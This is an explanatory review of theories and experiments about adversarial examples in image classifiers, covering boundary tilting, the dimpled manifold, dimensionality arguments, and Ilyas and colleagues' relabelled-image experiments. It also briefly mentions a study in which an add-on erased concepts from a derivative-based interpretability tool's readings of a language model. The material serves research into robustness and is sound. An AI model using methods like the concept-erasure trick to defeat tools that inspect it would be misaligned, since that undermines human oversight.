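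A large gradient does not guarantee an adversarial example, because neurons switch on and off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore constructed a perturbation explicitly. They added the perpendicular parts of all the neurons that push the output towards the opposite class and subtracted those of all the neurons that push it towards the current one. Moving the input in that direction strengthens the active neurons in the first group without strengthening any in the second. The direction is the same for every input in a class, but the distance varies.

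The theorem is more informative about how the effect scales than about networks of practical size. It requires at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d) empty dimensions, which Melamed and colleagues call a limitation of their proof technique. For an image with 3,072 values, that allows about eight neurons. The bound on the perturbation's length is also loose. If a quarter of the neurons are active and favour the opposite class, the bound for a score of 5 is over 220, while an input whose 3,072 values are about 1 in size has a length of only 55. In very high dimensions, the perturbation becomes tiny relative to the input, because training practically stops once the scores reach about log²d, while the length of an input grows like √d.

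In experiments closer to practice, they projected MNIST onto 32 dimensions, trained a three-layer network with different initial weight scales in its first layer, and attacked 200 random images with PGD. Smaller initial weights made the network harder to fool when the attacker could leave the data subspace, but made almost no difference when the attacker had to stay inside it. The network's vulnerability therefore comes partly from the untrained directions and partly from directions in which the data vary.

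Photographs satisfy the theorem's main assumption only approximately. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions contain 95% of the variance, and the other 2,856 share the remaining 5%. On average, each of the 216 has about 250 times the variance of each of the others. Images also lie near a curved surface rather than a flat one, so a direction that leaves the surface at one image may run along it at another. Melamed and colleagues describe extending the theorem to curved surfaces as an open problem.

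### Robust solutions that gradient descent misses

In those examples, smaller initial weights would remove much of the problem. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where smaller weights would not help as much. The data form k clusters, each with its own label and a centre of length √d, and the centres are almost perpendicular to one another.

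Suppose d = 10,000 and k = 100, with exactly perpendicular cluster centres and no noise within each cluster. A robust network needs one neuron per cluster. The neuron for a cluster centred at μ has weights 4μ/d and a bias of −2. An input at a cluster's centre gives that cluster's neuron a value of 4 − 2 = 2, while every other neuron gets −2 and stays off. To switch off the active neuron, an attacker must move the input by 50, half its length.

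A linear classifier can label the same data correctly if its weight vector is the sum of all the centres, each multiplied by its label and divided by d. Its score at each centre is 1 or −1, and the vector has length 0.1, so a move of 10 can cancel the score. This move adds 1% of each of the 100 centres, and each addition changes the score by 0.01, for a total change of 1. In the robust network, the same move changes each neuron's value by only 0.04, so no neuron switches on or off.

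Frei and colleagues proved that gradient descent, in the limit of very small steps, produces networks with the same weakness as the linear classifier. Once the training loss is low enough, the network classifies new data well, but a perturbation of length around √(d/k) changes its prediction. The perturbation depends only on the cluster centres and labels, so it works on nearly all inputs and on every network that training could produce. The result holds for any network width and does not depend directly on the initial weights.

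This perturbation lies in the span of the data, so it does not use untrained weights, and each pattern in it predicts a label. But each training input contains one pattern at full strength, and none combines faint traces of a hundred. The robust network and the fragile one both fit every training example, so which one results depends on the training method. Li, Pan and colleagues' result on feature averaging has the same form.

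### Boundaries that lie close to the data

Two further accounts describe the problem in terms of the decision boundary, the surface where a classifier's answer changes. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, picture the data as a thin sheet that the boundary crosses. If the boundary is perpendicular to the sheet, most points on the sheet are far from it. If the boundary tilts until it lies almost flat against the sheet, it can still cross the sheet along the same line and classify nearly every point as before, but a short move off the sheet now crosses the boundary.

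In their example, the data have a variance of 1 along the sheet and 0.000001 across it. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of inputs but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical input, since the distance is proportional to the cosine of the angle. At 89 degrees, the boundary would be 57 times closer than an upright one and would classify about 1.8% of inputs differently. If the variance across the sheet were exactly zero, no classification would change at any angle below 90 degrees, as in the linear model with 990 untrained directions.

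Tanay and Griffin trained a linear support vector machine to separate handwritten 3s from 7s at seven levels of regularisation, the penalty that keeps weights small. They measured its tilt as the angle between the learned weights and the line joining the two class averages. The angle was about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation and 83 degrees with the weakest, and test accuracy was highest in between. Some tilt therefore improved accuracy, but further tilt only helped the classifier fit the peculiarities of its training set.

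Tanay and Griffin classify adversarial examples by whether the tilt of the decision boundary improves accuracy. If it does, the attacker is exploiting a fragile signal that helps to predict the label. If another boundary would be at least as accurate with less tilt, the vulnerability is unnecessary. They suggest that adversarial examples for deep networks are of the unnecessary kind and result from overfitting. Their evidence is an analogy with an overfitted linear classifier, which is also fooled by faint, noise-like perturbations.

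In the MNIST experiment on boundary tilting, the weights never tilted along directions in which the data do not vary at all. A support vector machine builds its weights from training inputs, not from random starting weights. To overfit, it needs at least a little variation to separate one training example from another. Leftover initial weights and boundary tilting are therefore different mechanisms, although both involve directions in which the data hardly vary.

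A weight penalty restricts the tilt only if distances between images in the classifier's input match their distances in the original pixels. Tanay and Griffin rescaled every direction of the MNIST data to have the same variance, a common preprocessing step called whitening. The classifier had a test error of only 1.5%, but a change of length around 10⁻¹⁸ in the original pixels was enough to alter its answer. Whitening had magnified tiny numerical errors in directions where the data should not vary, and the classifier had used them.

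*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes a similar explanation for deep networks. It adopts the common assumption that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. In this account, training first pulls the decision boundary close to the surface. It then presses shallow dimples into the boundary, so that the boundary passes just below the training images of one class and just above those of the other, leaving each image on the correct side. An attacker can therefore push an image across the boundary by moving it a short distance off the surface.

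In this account, training increases the network's response to unfamiliar changes rather than just failing to remove it. If the score changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the surface, a slight bend in the boundary can separate neighbouring images of different classes. Without that steepness, the boundary would have to bend sharply within the surface. Shamir and colleagues conclude that limiting the network's gradients makes the network harder to train and therefore less accurate. If they are right, robust training can reduce accuracy even where the fragile directions have no predictive value.

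The perpendicular gradient can grow even though the proof shows that each neuron's perpendicular weights never change. The gradient of a ReLU network adds up the weights of only the active neurons, and training can change which neurons are active and how much each one contributes to the sum.

Shamir and colleagues trained small networks on data lying on a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three, and saw the decision boundary first approach the data and then form dimples. These examples have only one direction off the surface, while images have thousands, so two networks could both have boundaries close to the surface but in different directions. Their model explains why adversarial perturbations are small and look like noise, but it doesn't explain why they transfer between networks without some further reason for the directions to match.

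### When fragile and robust signals agree

The same perturbation can exploit both a signal that predicts the label and a choice that the data leave open. Suppose each input contains one robust coordinate equal to the label y and 100 fragile coordinates equal to 0.1y. Every coordinate predicts the label perfectly. All the data lie on a single line in 101 dimensions, so the loss depends only on the total score, not on how much each coordinate contributes to it.

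Gradient descent on squared error, starting from zero, again gives each coordinate a weight proportional to its size. The robust coordinate gets a weight of 0.5 and each fragile one gets 0.05, so the robust coordinate supplies half of the score and the fragile ones together supply the other half. If an attacker moves every coordinate by 0.2 against the label, the robust contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the combined fragile contribution falls from 0.5 to −0.5. The total is then −0.1, so the classifier predicts the wrong label. A classifier that used only the robust coordinate would have the same training loss, but its score would fall only from 1 to 0.8 under the same attack.

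The training data contain no input in which the robust and fragile signals disagree, so they do not determine which signal to follow. One such input would determine this, for example one with a robust coordinate of 1, fragile coordinates of −0.1 and the label +1. To fit both examples, the classifier would need the fragile coordinates to contribute nothing, and gradient descent from zero would give them no weight. Without this input, every model trained from zero in this way learns the same fragile weights, so attacks transfer between models.

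Signals in photographs sometimes disagree, but rarely as strongly as under attack. In the earlier example of ships and aeroplanes, the attacker moves the chessboard feature by 3.1 units, or about 3.6 within-class standard deviations. Only about one ship in 6,000 would be that far below average without an attack, so a training set with 5,000 ships would contain about one. An attacker who reverses hundreds of such signals at once produces a combination that the training set almost certainly lacks.

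Adding examples in which the robust and fragile signals disagree does not always favour the robust signal. In Tsipras and colleagues' model with one strong coordinate and 10,000 weak ones, the average of the weak coordinates is right in about 83% of the cases where it disagrees with the strong one. The data therefore determine that the most accurate classifier follows the fragile signals in most disagreements, and more ordinary data would not change this.

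### How far each class extends

Unless something restricts a network's behaviour away from real images, it may confidently assign many meaningless inputs to a class. Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how far a network's classes extend in this way. For each class of CIFAR-10, they studied all the inputs that a network assigns to it with over 90% confidence. They sampled this region by starting from images of pure random noise and following the gradient until the confidence passed 90%. They then calculated the participation ratio of the samples,

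$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where the λ_j are the variances along the samples' principal directions. If the variance is equal in n directions and zero elsewhere, the ratio is n.

For a standard network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. A second measure, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for real images. Salvatore and colleagues argue that because each class fills so much of the space, every image is close to every class, and that this causes adversarial examples.

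In a comparison of 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. In one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, some samples from the classes with the lowest ratios were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer. Samples from standard networks looked like noise.

The figure of 3,060 is not a dimension in the strict sense, because the region of images that the network classifies with more than 90% confidence has all 3,072 dimensions. A network's confidence changes continuously with its input, so an image with a confidence of 95% stays above 90% after a small enough change in any direction. The same is true of a robust network or a perfect one, and a person would also still see a cat after a faint enough change in any direction. The real images are a sample of pictures that people took, not all the inputs that people would recognise, so comparing them with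 the network's region exaggerates the gap.

The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, which depends heavily on where the search began. A million samples of uniform noise have a ratio of about 3,072/(1 + 3,072/1,000,000) = 3,063 without any network. For standard networks, the search moved the noise only a little before reaching 90% confidence, and the variances clustered around 0.1, close to the 1/12 of uniform noise. The ratio of 3,060 therefore mostly reflects the starting points.

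The result still shows that a standard network will confidently assign almost any noise image to any class after a small change. But that is a form of adversarial vulnerability, so it cannot independently explain why the network is vulnerable. Differences in vulnerability also explain some of the trend across the 18 networks. If a network is harder to fool, the search has to move further from the noise, which gives the samples more opportunity to become alike.

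Salvatore and colleagues also model each class region as an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072, the average squared distance to it from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but an attacker with ε = 8/255 can move an image by at most 1.74. In this model, high dimension alone brings the classes much closer, but not close enough for the usual attacks to succeed.

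### Attacks that stay on the data manifold

Adversarial examples can also lie in directions that the data cover, so an attacker restricted to realistic images can still succeed. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), Stutz, Hein and Schiele approximated the manifold of images and found adversarial examples on it, although ordinary attacks left the manifold. An adversarial example on the manifold is a plausible image that the network gets wrong, so they regard robustness to such examples as essentially the same thing as ordinary generalisation. More training data should therefore reduce these errors, but data from the same manifold need not fix the network's response to changes that leave it.

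Whether a perturbation counts as leaving the manifold also depends on how the manifold is approximated. Shamir and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. They note that image compression mainly works by discarding fine detail, so the autoencoder could lose a faint texture that helps identify ships. A perturbation that reversed this texture would then count as leaving the manifold, even though it exploited a predictive signal. Finding that ordinary attacks leave an approximate manifold therefore does not show that they exploit meaningless directions.

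A network's design can extend what it learns in one part of an image to parts where the training data do not vary. In a fully connected network, the weight on an MNIST edge pixel that is always black can keep its random initial value. A convolutional network, however, applies the same small filter across the whole image, so the weights that process the edge also process the centre, where the data do vary. A 3 × 3 colour filter has only 27 weights, and small patches of photographs vary at least slightly in all 27 directions.

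*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern inside language models, whose internal states occupy only a small part of the space available to them. Mackey and colleagues studied a tool that uses a model's derivatives to read concepts from those states. They proved that, under mild conditions, the derivatives in directions the states do not use can be changed without changing the model's outputs on its data, and they trained a small add-on that erased concepts from the tool's readings in this way. However, the tool worked substantially worse when they removed the unused directions from the calculation, so the derivatives there had been informative even though the data did not fix them. They attribute this to regularisation and the limits on what the network can represent. The same influences could make separately trained image networks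 respond alike to unfamiliar changes, which would help to explain transfer.

### Whether high dimension is enough

A rival explanation is that every classifier of high-dimensional inputs is vulnerable, however it was trained. This explanation relies on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that fills a substantial share of the space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trace the argument to Gilmer and colleagues, who showed that even an optimal classifier of data on two concentric spheres has adversarial examples.

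Shafahi and colleagues proved a more general version for images whose n values lie between 0 and 1. If a classifier assigns less than half of this cube to a class, an image from that class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If the images filled the cube evenly, U would be 1, and a distance of 1 would be enough for over 99% of them.

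Real classes occupy a tiny part of the cube. Even if a class spread evenly over half the range of each of 3,072 pixel values, its density would be 2^3,072, and the theorem would give no useful bound until ε reached about 26, which is more than the typical distance of 22.6 between two random points in the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the regions containing real image classes shrink exponentially as resolution rises, which breaks the assumption behind results of this kind. Robust classification may therefore be possible in principle, though a small region does not guarantee it.

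Yet they also found that adversarial examples become easier to make at higher resolution. They reduced the same high-resolution photographs to several sizes and attacked a range of networks, including some designed to be robust. The distortion needed for a given success rate fell steadily as image size increased. Making a network give a particular wrong answer took only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and this difference also shrank as the images got larger. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

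Tanay and Griffin had seen no such effect when they enlarged MNIST digits by interpolation from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels. The length of the perturbation that fooled their linear classifier rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the width of the image, so the perturbation was no less visible. Interpolation adds pixels but no detail, whereas a larger photograph contains fine textures that the smaller one lacks. Those textures could supply both additional fragile signals that predict the label and additional directions in which the data hardly vary. The resolution results therefore fit both explanations of adversarial examples.

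High dimension has a clearer effect on networks with random weights. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a single gradient step on the input changes the answer of an untrained convolutional network with at least 95% probability. The step's length is typically around 1/√d of the input's length, up to a constant, where d is the number of input values. For an image with 3,072 values, 1/√d is about 1.8%. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers, smooth activation functions and layers that do not widen too much. It requires no training data, so it cannot explain what a trained network has learned, but it shows that these networks are vulnerable before training. Standard training then has to reduce this vulnerability in every direction that an attacker could use, but doing so can lower the loss only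 in directions where the data vary.

A classifier with high-dimensional input can still be robust. In Salvatore and colleagues' comparison, one network has 71.07% robust accuracy, while the standard network has 0%. Both take the same 3,072 input values, so the difference comes from their design and training.

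## Experiments that train networks on non-robust features alone

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile signals in photographs really predict the label or whether attacks only exploit responses that training left to chance. In the first case, a network should be able to learn the task from those signals alone, while in the second, perturbations should contain nothing useful to learn. They used trained networks to edit photographs into two kinds of training set. One kind keeps, as far as possible, only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. The other leaves the images almost unchanged but gives them new labels that only the fragile features match. For each kind, they trained a new network by standard training and tested it on ordinary images.

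### Images rebuilt from a robust network

For CIFAR-10, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, adversarially on the original images, with perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 0.5. Let g(x) be its activations in the layer just before the output.
2. Take a training image x with label y, and draw another training image at random, ignoring its label.
3. Change the pixels of the randomly drawn image by gradient descent until its activations are close to those of x. Ilyas and colleagues took 1,000 steps of length 0.1, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1, to approximate

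$$\min_{x_r}\ \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2.$$

4. Store the result x_r with the label y, and repeat for every training image.
5. Train a new network on the stored images by standard training.

Suppose x is an image of a frog and the random starting image shows a truck. The rebuilt image produces nearly the same activations in the robust network as the frog image does. A pattern that the robust network does not use, such as a faint chessboard, should keep the value it had in the truck image. Since the truck image was chosen at random, that value cannot help to predict "frog". The method aims for a data set in which every feature the robust network uses is as useful as before and every other feature has zero correlation with the label. It only approximates this, because it assumes that gradient descent does not change the features it is not matching.

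The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images:

| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, on images rebuilt from the adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, on images rebuilt from a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

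Standard training on the rebuilt images produced a partly robust network, even though the training included no attacks. The last row is the control, which used images rebuilt from a standard network. Rebuilding might itself add robustness, perhaps because mixing two images smooths out fine detail, but training on the control images produced almost none.

Each control image still looks mostly like its random starting image, so a person might see a truck labeled "frog". A network trained on these images nevertheless classified 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly.

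Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new network had a different architecture from the one that produced the rebuilt images. This is evidence against the idea that the images encode the original network's weights, because the new architecture has no matching place for them.

Training on the rebuilt images transfers only part of the robustness. At ε = 0.5, the network trained on them had a robust accuracy of 21.85%, compared with 70.90% for the adversarially trained one. Starting the rebuilding from random noise instead of a training image raised the figure to 29.40%, with 84.10% accuracy on unattacked images. To explain the remaining loss, Ilyas and colleagues examined a network with 48.27% robust accuracy on the original test images at ε = 0.25. Its robust accuracy was 77.33% on the rebuilt images it had trained on and 62.49% on rebuilt versions of the test images. Part of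 the loss is therefore ordinary overfitting, and part comes from the difference between rebuilt and real images. Using up to 2,500 PGD steps or a second type of attack did not lower the 48.27% figure, so a weak attack does not explain it.

Larger perturbations remove nearly all the benefit. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ limits and measured 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for their adversarially trained network at 8/255. The 8/255 limit allows an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, more than three times the largest Ilyas and colleagues tried.

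In *Discussion and Author Responses*, a reply to critics of the original paper, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) conclude that no standard ingredient of training, such as the optimiser or the architecture, makes a network fragile on every data set. Networks trained with the same ingredients on rebuilt images became partly robust. Engstrom and colleagues add that the data need not be the only cause of fragility, because a useful but fragile feature makes a network vulnerable only if the network learns it.

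However, this result does not distinguish between the two explanations of adversarial examples. In the frog rebuilt from a truck, the robust signals indicate a frog, the fragile signals indicate a truck, and the label is "frog". Ordinary training sets almost never contain such conflicts. The rebuilt set contains thousands, and the label always matches the robust signals. Training on these images should improve robustness whether the fragile signals were necessary for high accuracy or just one of several ways to fit the data. Testing what perturbations contain requires images whose labels match the fragile signals.

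### A dog with the label "cat"

Ilyas and colleagues illustrate their other construction with a picture of a dog. The picture might come from Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

The procedure starts with a standard network, here called the source network, which correctly classifies the photograph as a dog. The experimenter picks a target class, "cat", and runs PGD so that each step lowers the loss for "cat" instead of raising the loss for the true class. The attack takes 100 steps of length 0.1 and may change the photograph by an ℓ2 length of at most 3. A photograph of the usual 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so if a change of length 3 were spread evenly, each value would move by about 0.008, or 2 of the 255 brightness levels. On CIFAR-10 the limit is 0.5, which is about the same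 per value.

The source network now classifies the picture as a cat, while a person still sees the same dog. The experimenter labels the picture "cat" and repeats the process for every other training image, each with its own target class. A new network, starting from random weights, then trains on these pictures and labels. The experimenter tests it on unperturbed photographs with their true labels.

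Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes in two ways. In the random version, they drew each target uniformly from all the classes. In the fixed version, they numbered the classes and gave every image the label of the next class, or of the first class if the image belonged to the last. In Restricted ImageNet, every dog is therefore labelled "cat", and every insect, the last class, is labelled "dog". CIFAR-10 orders its classes differently, so its dogs are labelled "frog".

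A person who learned the classes from the fixed version would call dogs cats and get every test photograph wrong, as would a network that learned from ears, muzzles and outlines. The new network can classify an ordinary cat correctly only if it learned something from the faint patterns on pictures of dogs and ordinary photographs of cats contain something similar. The procedure doesn't guarantee this, because the attack is optimized only to change the source network's output and could do so with any pattern that network responds to.

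The earlier example with 101 coordinates makes the two possibilities concrete. Each ordinary input has one robust coordinate equal to its class y and 100 fragile coordinates equal to 0.1y. Suppose the attacker can move every coordinate by 0.2 and every input gets the opposite label, t = −y. Moving all the coordinates towards t leaves the robust one at −0.8t and changes each fragile one to 0.1t. Gradient descent on squared error, starting from zero, gives the robust coordinate a weight of −0.49 and each fragile coordinate a weight of 0.061. For an unmodified input, the score is then

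$$-0.49\,y + 100 \times 0.061 \times 0.1\,y \approx 0.12\,y.$$

The new classifier is right about every ordinary input, even though every label in its training set was wrong.

Now suppose that the 100 extra coordinates are always zero in ordinary data, and that the source model responds to them only because of weights left over from initialization. The attack sets each coordinate to 0.2 or −0.2, and the new classifier learns to classify by that pattern. Ordinary inputs lack the pattern, so the classifier's predictions on them depend only on the robust coordinate. Its weight on that coordinate is −0.17, which makes it wrong about every ordinary input.

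Engstrom and colleagues use the same reasoning to rule out features like the earlier example, which adds edge brightness to a robust feature. The attack would change only the brightness, so the fixed version would pair the robust part with the wrong label, and the new network would fail.

### Why both random and fixed labels are needed

With random labels, the visible content of a picture doesn't help predict its new label, because a dog is as likely to be labeled "ship" as "dog". The new network has little to learn from except the perturbations, so the random version is a sensitive test of whether perturbations contain anything that helps classify ordinary images.

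However, the perturbations might help the network by slightly changing robust features. Engstrom and colleagues consider a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can move by at most 0.1. Assigning labels at random removes the feature's correlation with the label. The attack then moves the feature to 1.1 for cats labeled "cat" and 0.9 for cats labeled "dog", and to −1.1 for dogs labeled "dog" and −0.9 for dogs labeled "cat". With "cat" coded as +1 and "dog" as −1, the average of label times feature rises from 0 to 0.1. A network could learn this weak correlation in training, and the same feature would separate cats from dogs perfectly on ordinary images. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated how much of the random-label result such small changes could explain.

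Fixed labels guard against this. If every cat is labeled "dog" and every dog is labeled "cat", the feature is 0.9 for pictures labeled "dog" and −0.9 for those labeled "cat", so the average of label times feature is −0.9. A network that learned from this feature would do worse on ordinary images.

Fixed labels also make the task harder. Every dog has the same new label, so shape predicts that label very well during training but leads to wrong answers on the test set. The fixed version therefore tests whether a network will learn the fragile signals even when the robust ones also fit its training labels. If the example with 101 coordinates had 50 fragile coordinates instead of 100, the robust coordinate would outweigh them, and the new classifier would be wrong about every test input.

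### What the new networks learned

Ilyas and colleagues report these accuracies on the original, unmodified test images:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing at random would give 10% on CIFAR-10. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% and 33.4% in their replication.

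The 64.4% accuracy on Restricted ImageNet does not come from guessing the most common class, although it may depend heavily on how well the network recognises dogs. The dataset's nine classes combine 203 ImageNet categories, of which 118 are dog breeds. Unless Ilyas and colleagues rebalanced the test images, about 58% of them show dogs, and a network that always answered "dog" would score 58%. But the fixed labels would not teach a network to do that, because pictures of dogs are labelled "cat". This makes "cat" the most common label in the training set, and it is correct for only about 2% of the test images.

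On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues also scored the network trained with fixed labels against the shifted labels, counting "frog" as correct for a dog. The network gave the shifted label for 16.2% of the test images and the true label for 43.7%, so it had learned more from the faint patterns than from the shapes, even though both predicted its training labels.

A further experiment repeated the construction with an adversarially trained source network. A perturbation of length 0.5 usually fails to change that network's answer, so the perturbed images should contain much less evidence for the target class. With fixed labels, the new network gave the true answer for only 5.8% of the test images and the shifted one for 65.5%. It had learned the shifted labels, calling dogs frogs, for example, as a person trained on these images would. The procedure therefore does not produce correct answers by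 itself, and the result depends on what the source network responds to. With random labels, accuracy was 25.2%, still well above chance. A robust network responds mainly to robust features, so an attack on it may well leave traces of them in the images.

It is also hard to choose when to stop training. Experimenters normally keep the version of a network that does best on held-out validation images, but here those images have the same altered labels as the training set, so a high validation score does not show that the network is accurate on ordinary pictures. In the comparison of source networks, Ilyas and colleagues therefore report accuracy at the end of training, not the best accuracy along the way. To check that their settings did not just happen to suit the usual test images, they also used CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers collected. Training with random labels gave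 55% accuracy on it, and training with fixed labels gave 44%.

These results appear to show that some adversarial perturbations contain signals that help to classify new, unattacked images. The fixed-label result is the stronger evidence, because the visible content of its training images works against the correct answer. If every perturbation exploited only a quirk of one network, both versions of the experiment should have failed.

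The accuracies do not measure how much a standard network depends on fragile signals. One network reached 63.3% after training on perturbed images with random labels, and another reached 85.40% after training on images rebuilt to keep the robust features. Together these figures far exceed the standard network's 95.3% because both kinds of signal identify many of the same images. Engstrom and colleagues accept that overfitting and other "bugs" can also cause adversarial examples, but argue that a network without those bugs would still be vulnerable if it relied on fragile signals that predict the label.

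### Which architectures share the same signals

If attacks transfer because separate networks learn the same fragile signals, the networks that learn most from one network's perturbations should also be fooled by them most often. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50.

They trained each architecture twice. The first time, they used CIFAR-10 images that they had perturbed with a ResNet-50 and given fixed wrong labels, and they measured the network's accuracy on ordinary test images. The second time, they trained on the original images in the standard way and measured how often adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50 also fooled the network. Accuracy after training on the wrong labels ranged from about 25% to 50%, and the transfer rate ranged from about 60% to 100%. The architectures that learned more from the ResNet-50's perturbations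 were also fooled by them more often.

The relabelled images alone show that perturbations contain something learnable, but not that it is related to transfer. Two networks with similar designs might be vulnerable to the same attack because they share a quirk, such as responding alike to patterns that photographs never contain. A shared quirk would raise the transfer rate without improving accuracy on ordinary photographs. The comparison links transfer rate to that accuracy, as one would expect if perturbations transfer because they change features that both networks use.

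The pattern also held when Ilyas and colleagues counted a transfer as successful only if the other network gave the wrong label the attacker had chosen. This result is harder to attribute to general fragility, which would not favor that label over other wrong ones.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that do not transfer between networks, and new networks could not learn the task from them. Engstrom and colleagues found that this result fell on the same trend line as the results for the five architectures.

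However, the experiment tested only five architectures, and all the perturbations came from a ResNet-50, which was one of the five. Some architectures may be better at learning from a confusing training set, and the experiment does not separate that ability from similarity to the ResNet-50. The result supports the proposed explanation of transfer but does not show how much of transfer it accounts for.

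### Medical images

Mouton and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of small medical images from the MedMNIST collection, including tissue slides, X-rays, ultrasound and CT scans. Medical images differ from everyday photographs in subject, equipment and classes, so they are useful for testing whether the same effect appears.

For each dataset, Mouton and colleagues trained a standard network and kept the training images it classified correctly. They used 100 steps of PGD to move each image towards a randomly chosen class, within a limit of ε = 4/255, then relabelled it as that class. To a radiologist, the images would look unchanged but mislabelled. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on the ordinary test images. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies for each class so that common classes do not dominate the score.

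The new networks scored well above chance on all five sets. They scored 59.24% on PathMNIST, which has nine types of tissue (chance is 11%), and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, which has two classes (chance is 50%). Raising the limit to 8/255 raised scores on some sets and lowered them on others, but every score stayed well above chance.

According to *MedMNIST v2* (2021), PathMNIST's training and validation images are 100,000 patches from slides of colorectal cancer, while its 7,180 test patches come from a different clinical centre. This makes it a more demanding test than its name suggests. Mouton and colleagues treat the test set as ordinary data and leave independently collected images to future work. But if the non-robust features only reflected one laboratory's staining or scanning, they should have been of little use on another centre's slides.

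All five experiments used random labels, which do not guard against traces of robust features as fixed labels do. They show the effect on a wider range of images, but they are weaker evidence than the fixed-label result on CIFAR-10.

Mouton and colleagues also measured what happens when training discourages fragile features. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss based on how much a network's output changes between an image and the worst perturbed version found for it. Balanced accuracy fell by 2 to 12 percentage points across the five datasets. On PathMNIST, it fell from 88.55% with standard training to 76.08%, and on OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans, from 82.90% to 72.60%. Under a strong combination of attacks, the adversarially trained networks kept between 57% and 74% balanced accuracy, while the standard networks kept almost none.

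Such a loss is consistent with the random-label result on the same datasets but, as on CIFAR-10, does not by itself prove that the fragile features were necessary.

The order reversed when Mouton and colleagues degraded the test images with noise, blur, changes of contrast, JPEG compression and similar effects:

| Balanced accuracy | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, ordinary test images | 88.55% | 76.08% |
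| PathMNIST, degraded test images | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST, ordinary test images | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| OctMNIST, degraded test images | 27.72% | 60.90% |

The networks trained only on perturbed images with random labels also did badly, falling to just above chance on most of the degraded sets. Nobody designed the noise or blur to fool a network, so fragile signals can fail even without an attacker. This is plausible for signals made of fine detail, which blur and compression remove and noise hides.

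PneumoniaMNIST was an exception, because adversarial training did not give the best result on its degraded images and the network trained only on perturbed images still performed strongly there. A feature that a deliberate attack can reverse may therefore survive blur and noise quite well. Mouton and colleagues note that they did not train the standard networks on degraded images. Doing so might have narrowed the gap on the other datasets.

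## Disputes over what the relabelled-image experiments show

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published several comments on the relabelled-image experiments, with replies from Engstrom and colleagues. The commenters accepted that networks can learn from wrongly labelled adversarial images, but some proposed other explanations. Engstrom and colleagues defended the limited claim that useful but fragile signals cause at least part of networks' vulnerability to adversarial attacks.

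### Traces of robust features

With random labels, a new network might learn from faint traces of robust features that the attack leaves in the images. To measure how much a classifier could learn from those traces, Goh took the ten class scores of a robust linear model trained on CIFAR-10. Each score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so Goh could calculate exactly how far an attack can move it and certify the scores as robust to perturbations of ℓ2 length 0.25. Goh then trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images, using only these ten scores for each image.

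This classifier labelled 23.5% of ordinary test images correctly after training with random labels and 6.81% after training with fixed wrong labels, compared with 10% by chance. The corresponding network for CIFAR-10 reached 63.3%, so the traces in the random-label experiment could account for about a quarter of that network's accuracy above chance. Goh instead compares the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88%, which matches the result for Restricted ImageNet.

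Goh calls this estimate a weak lower bound, because a deep robust network might reveal larger traces than a linear model. But the estimate could also be too high, for two reasons. The perturbations in the relabelled images were up to 0.5 long, twice the length for which Goh certified the features as robust, so some of the features may not count as robust in that experiment. The network may also have used fragile signals to classify the same images that the traces would have helped it classify.

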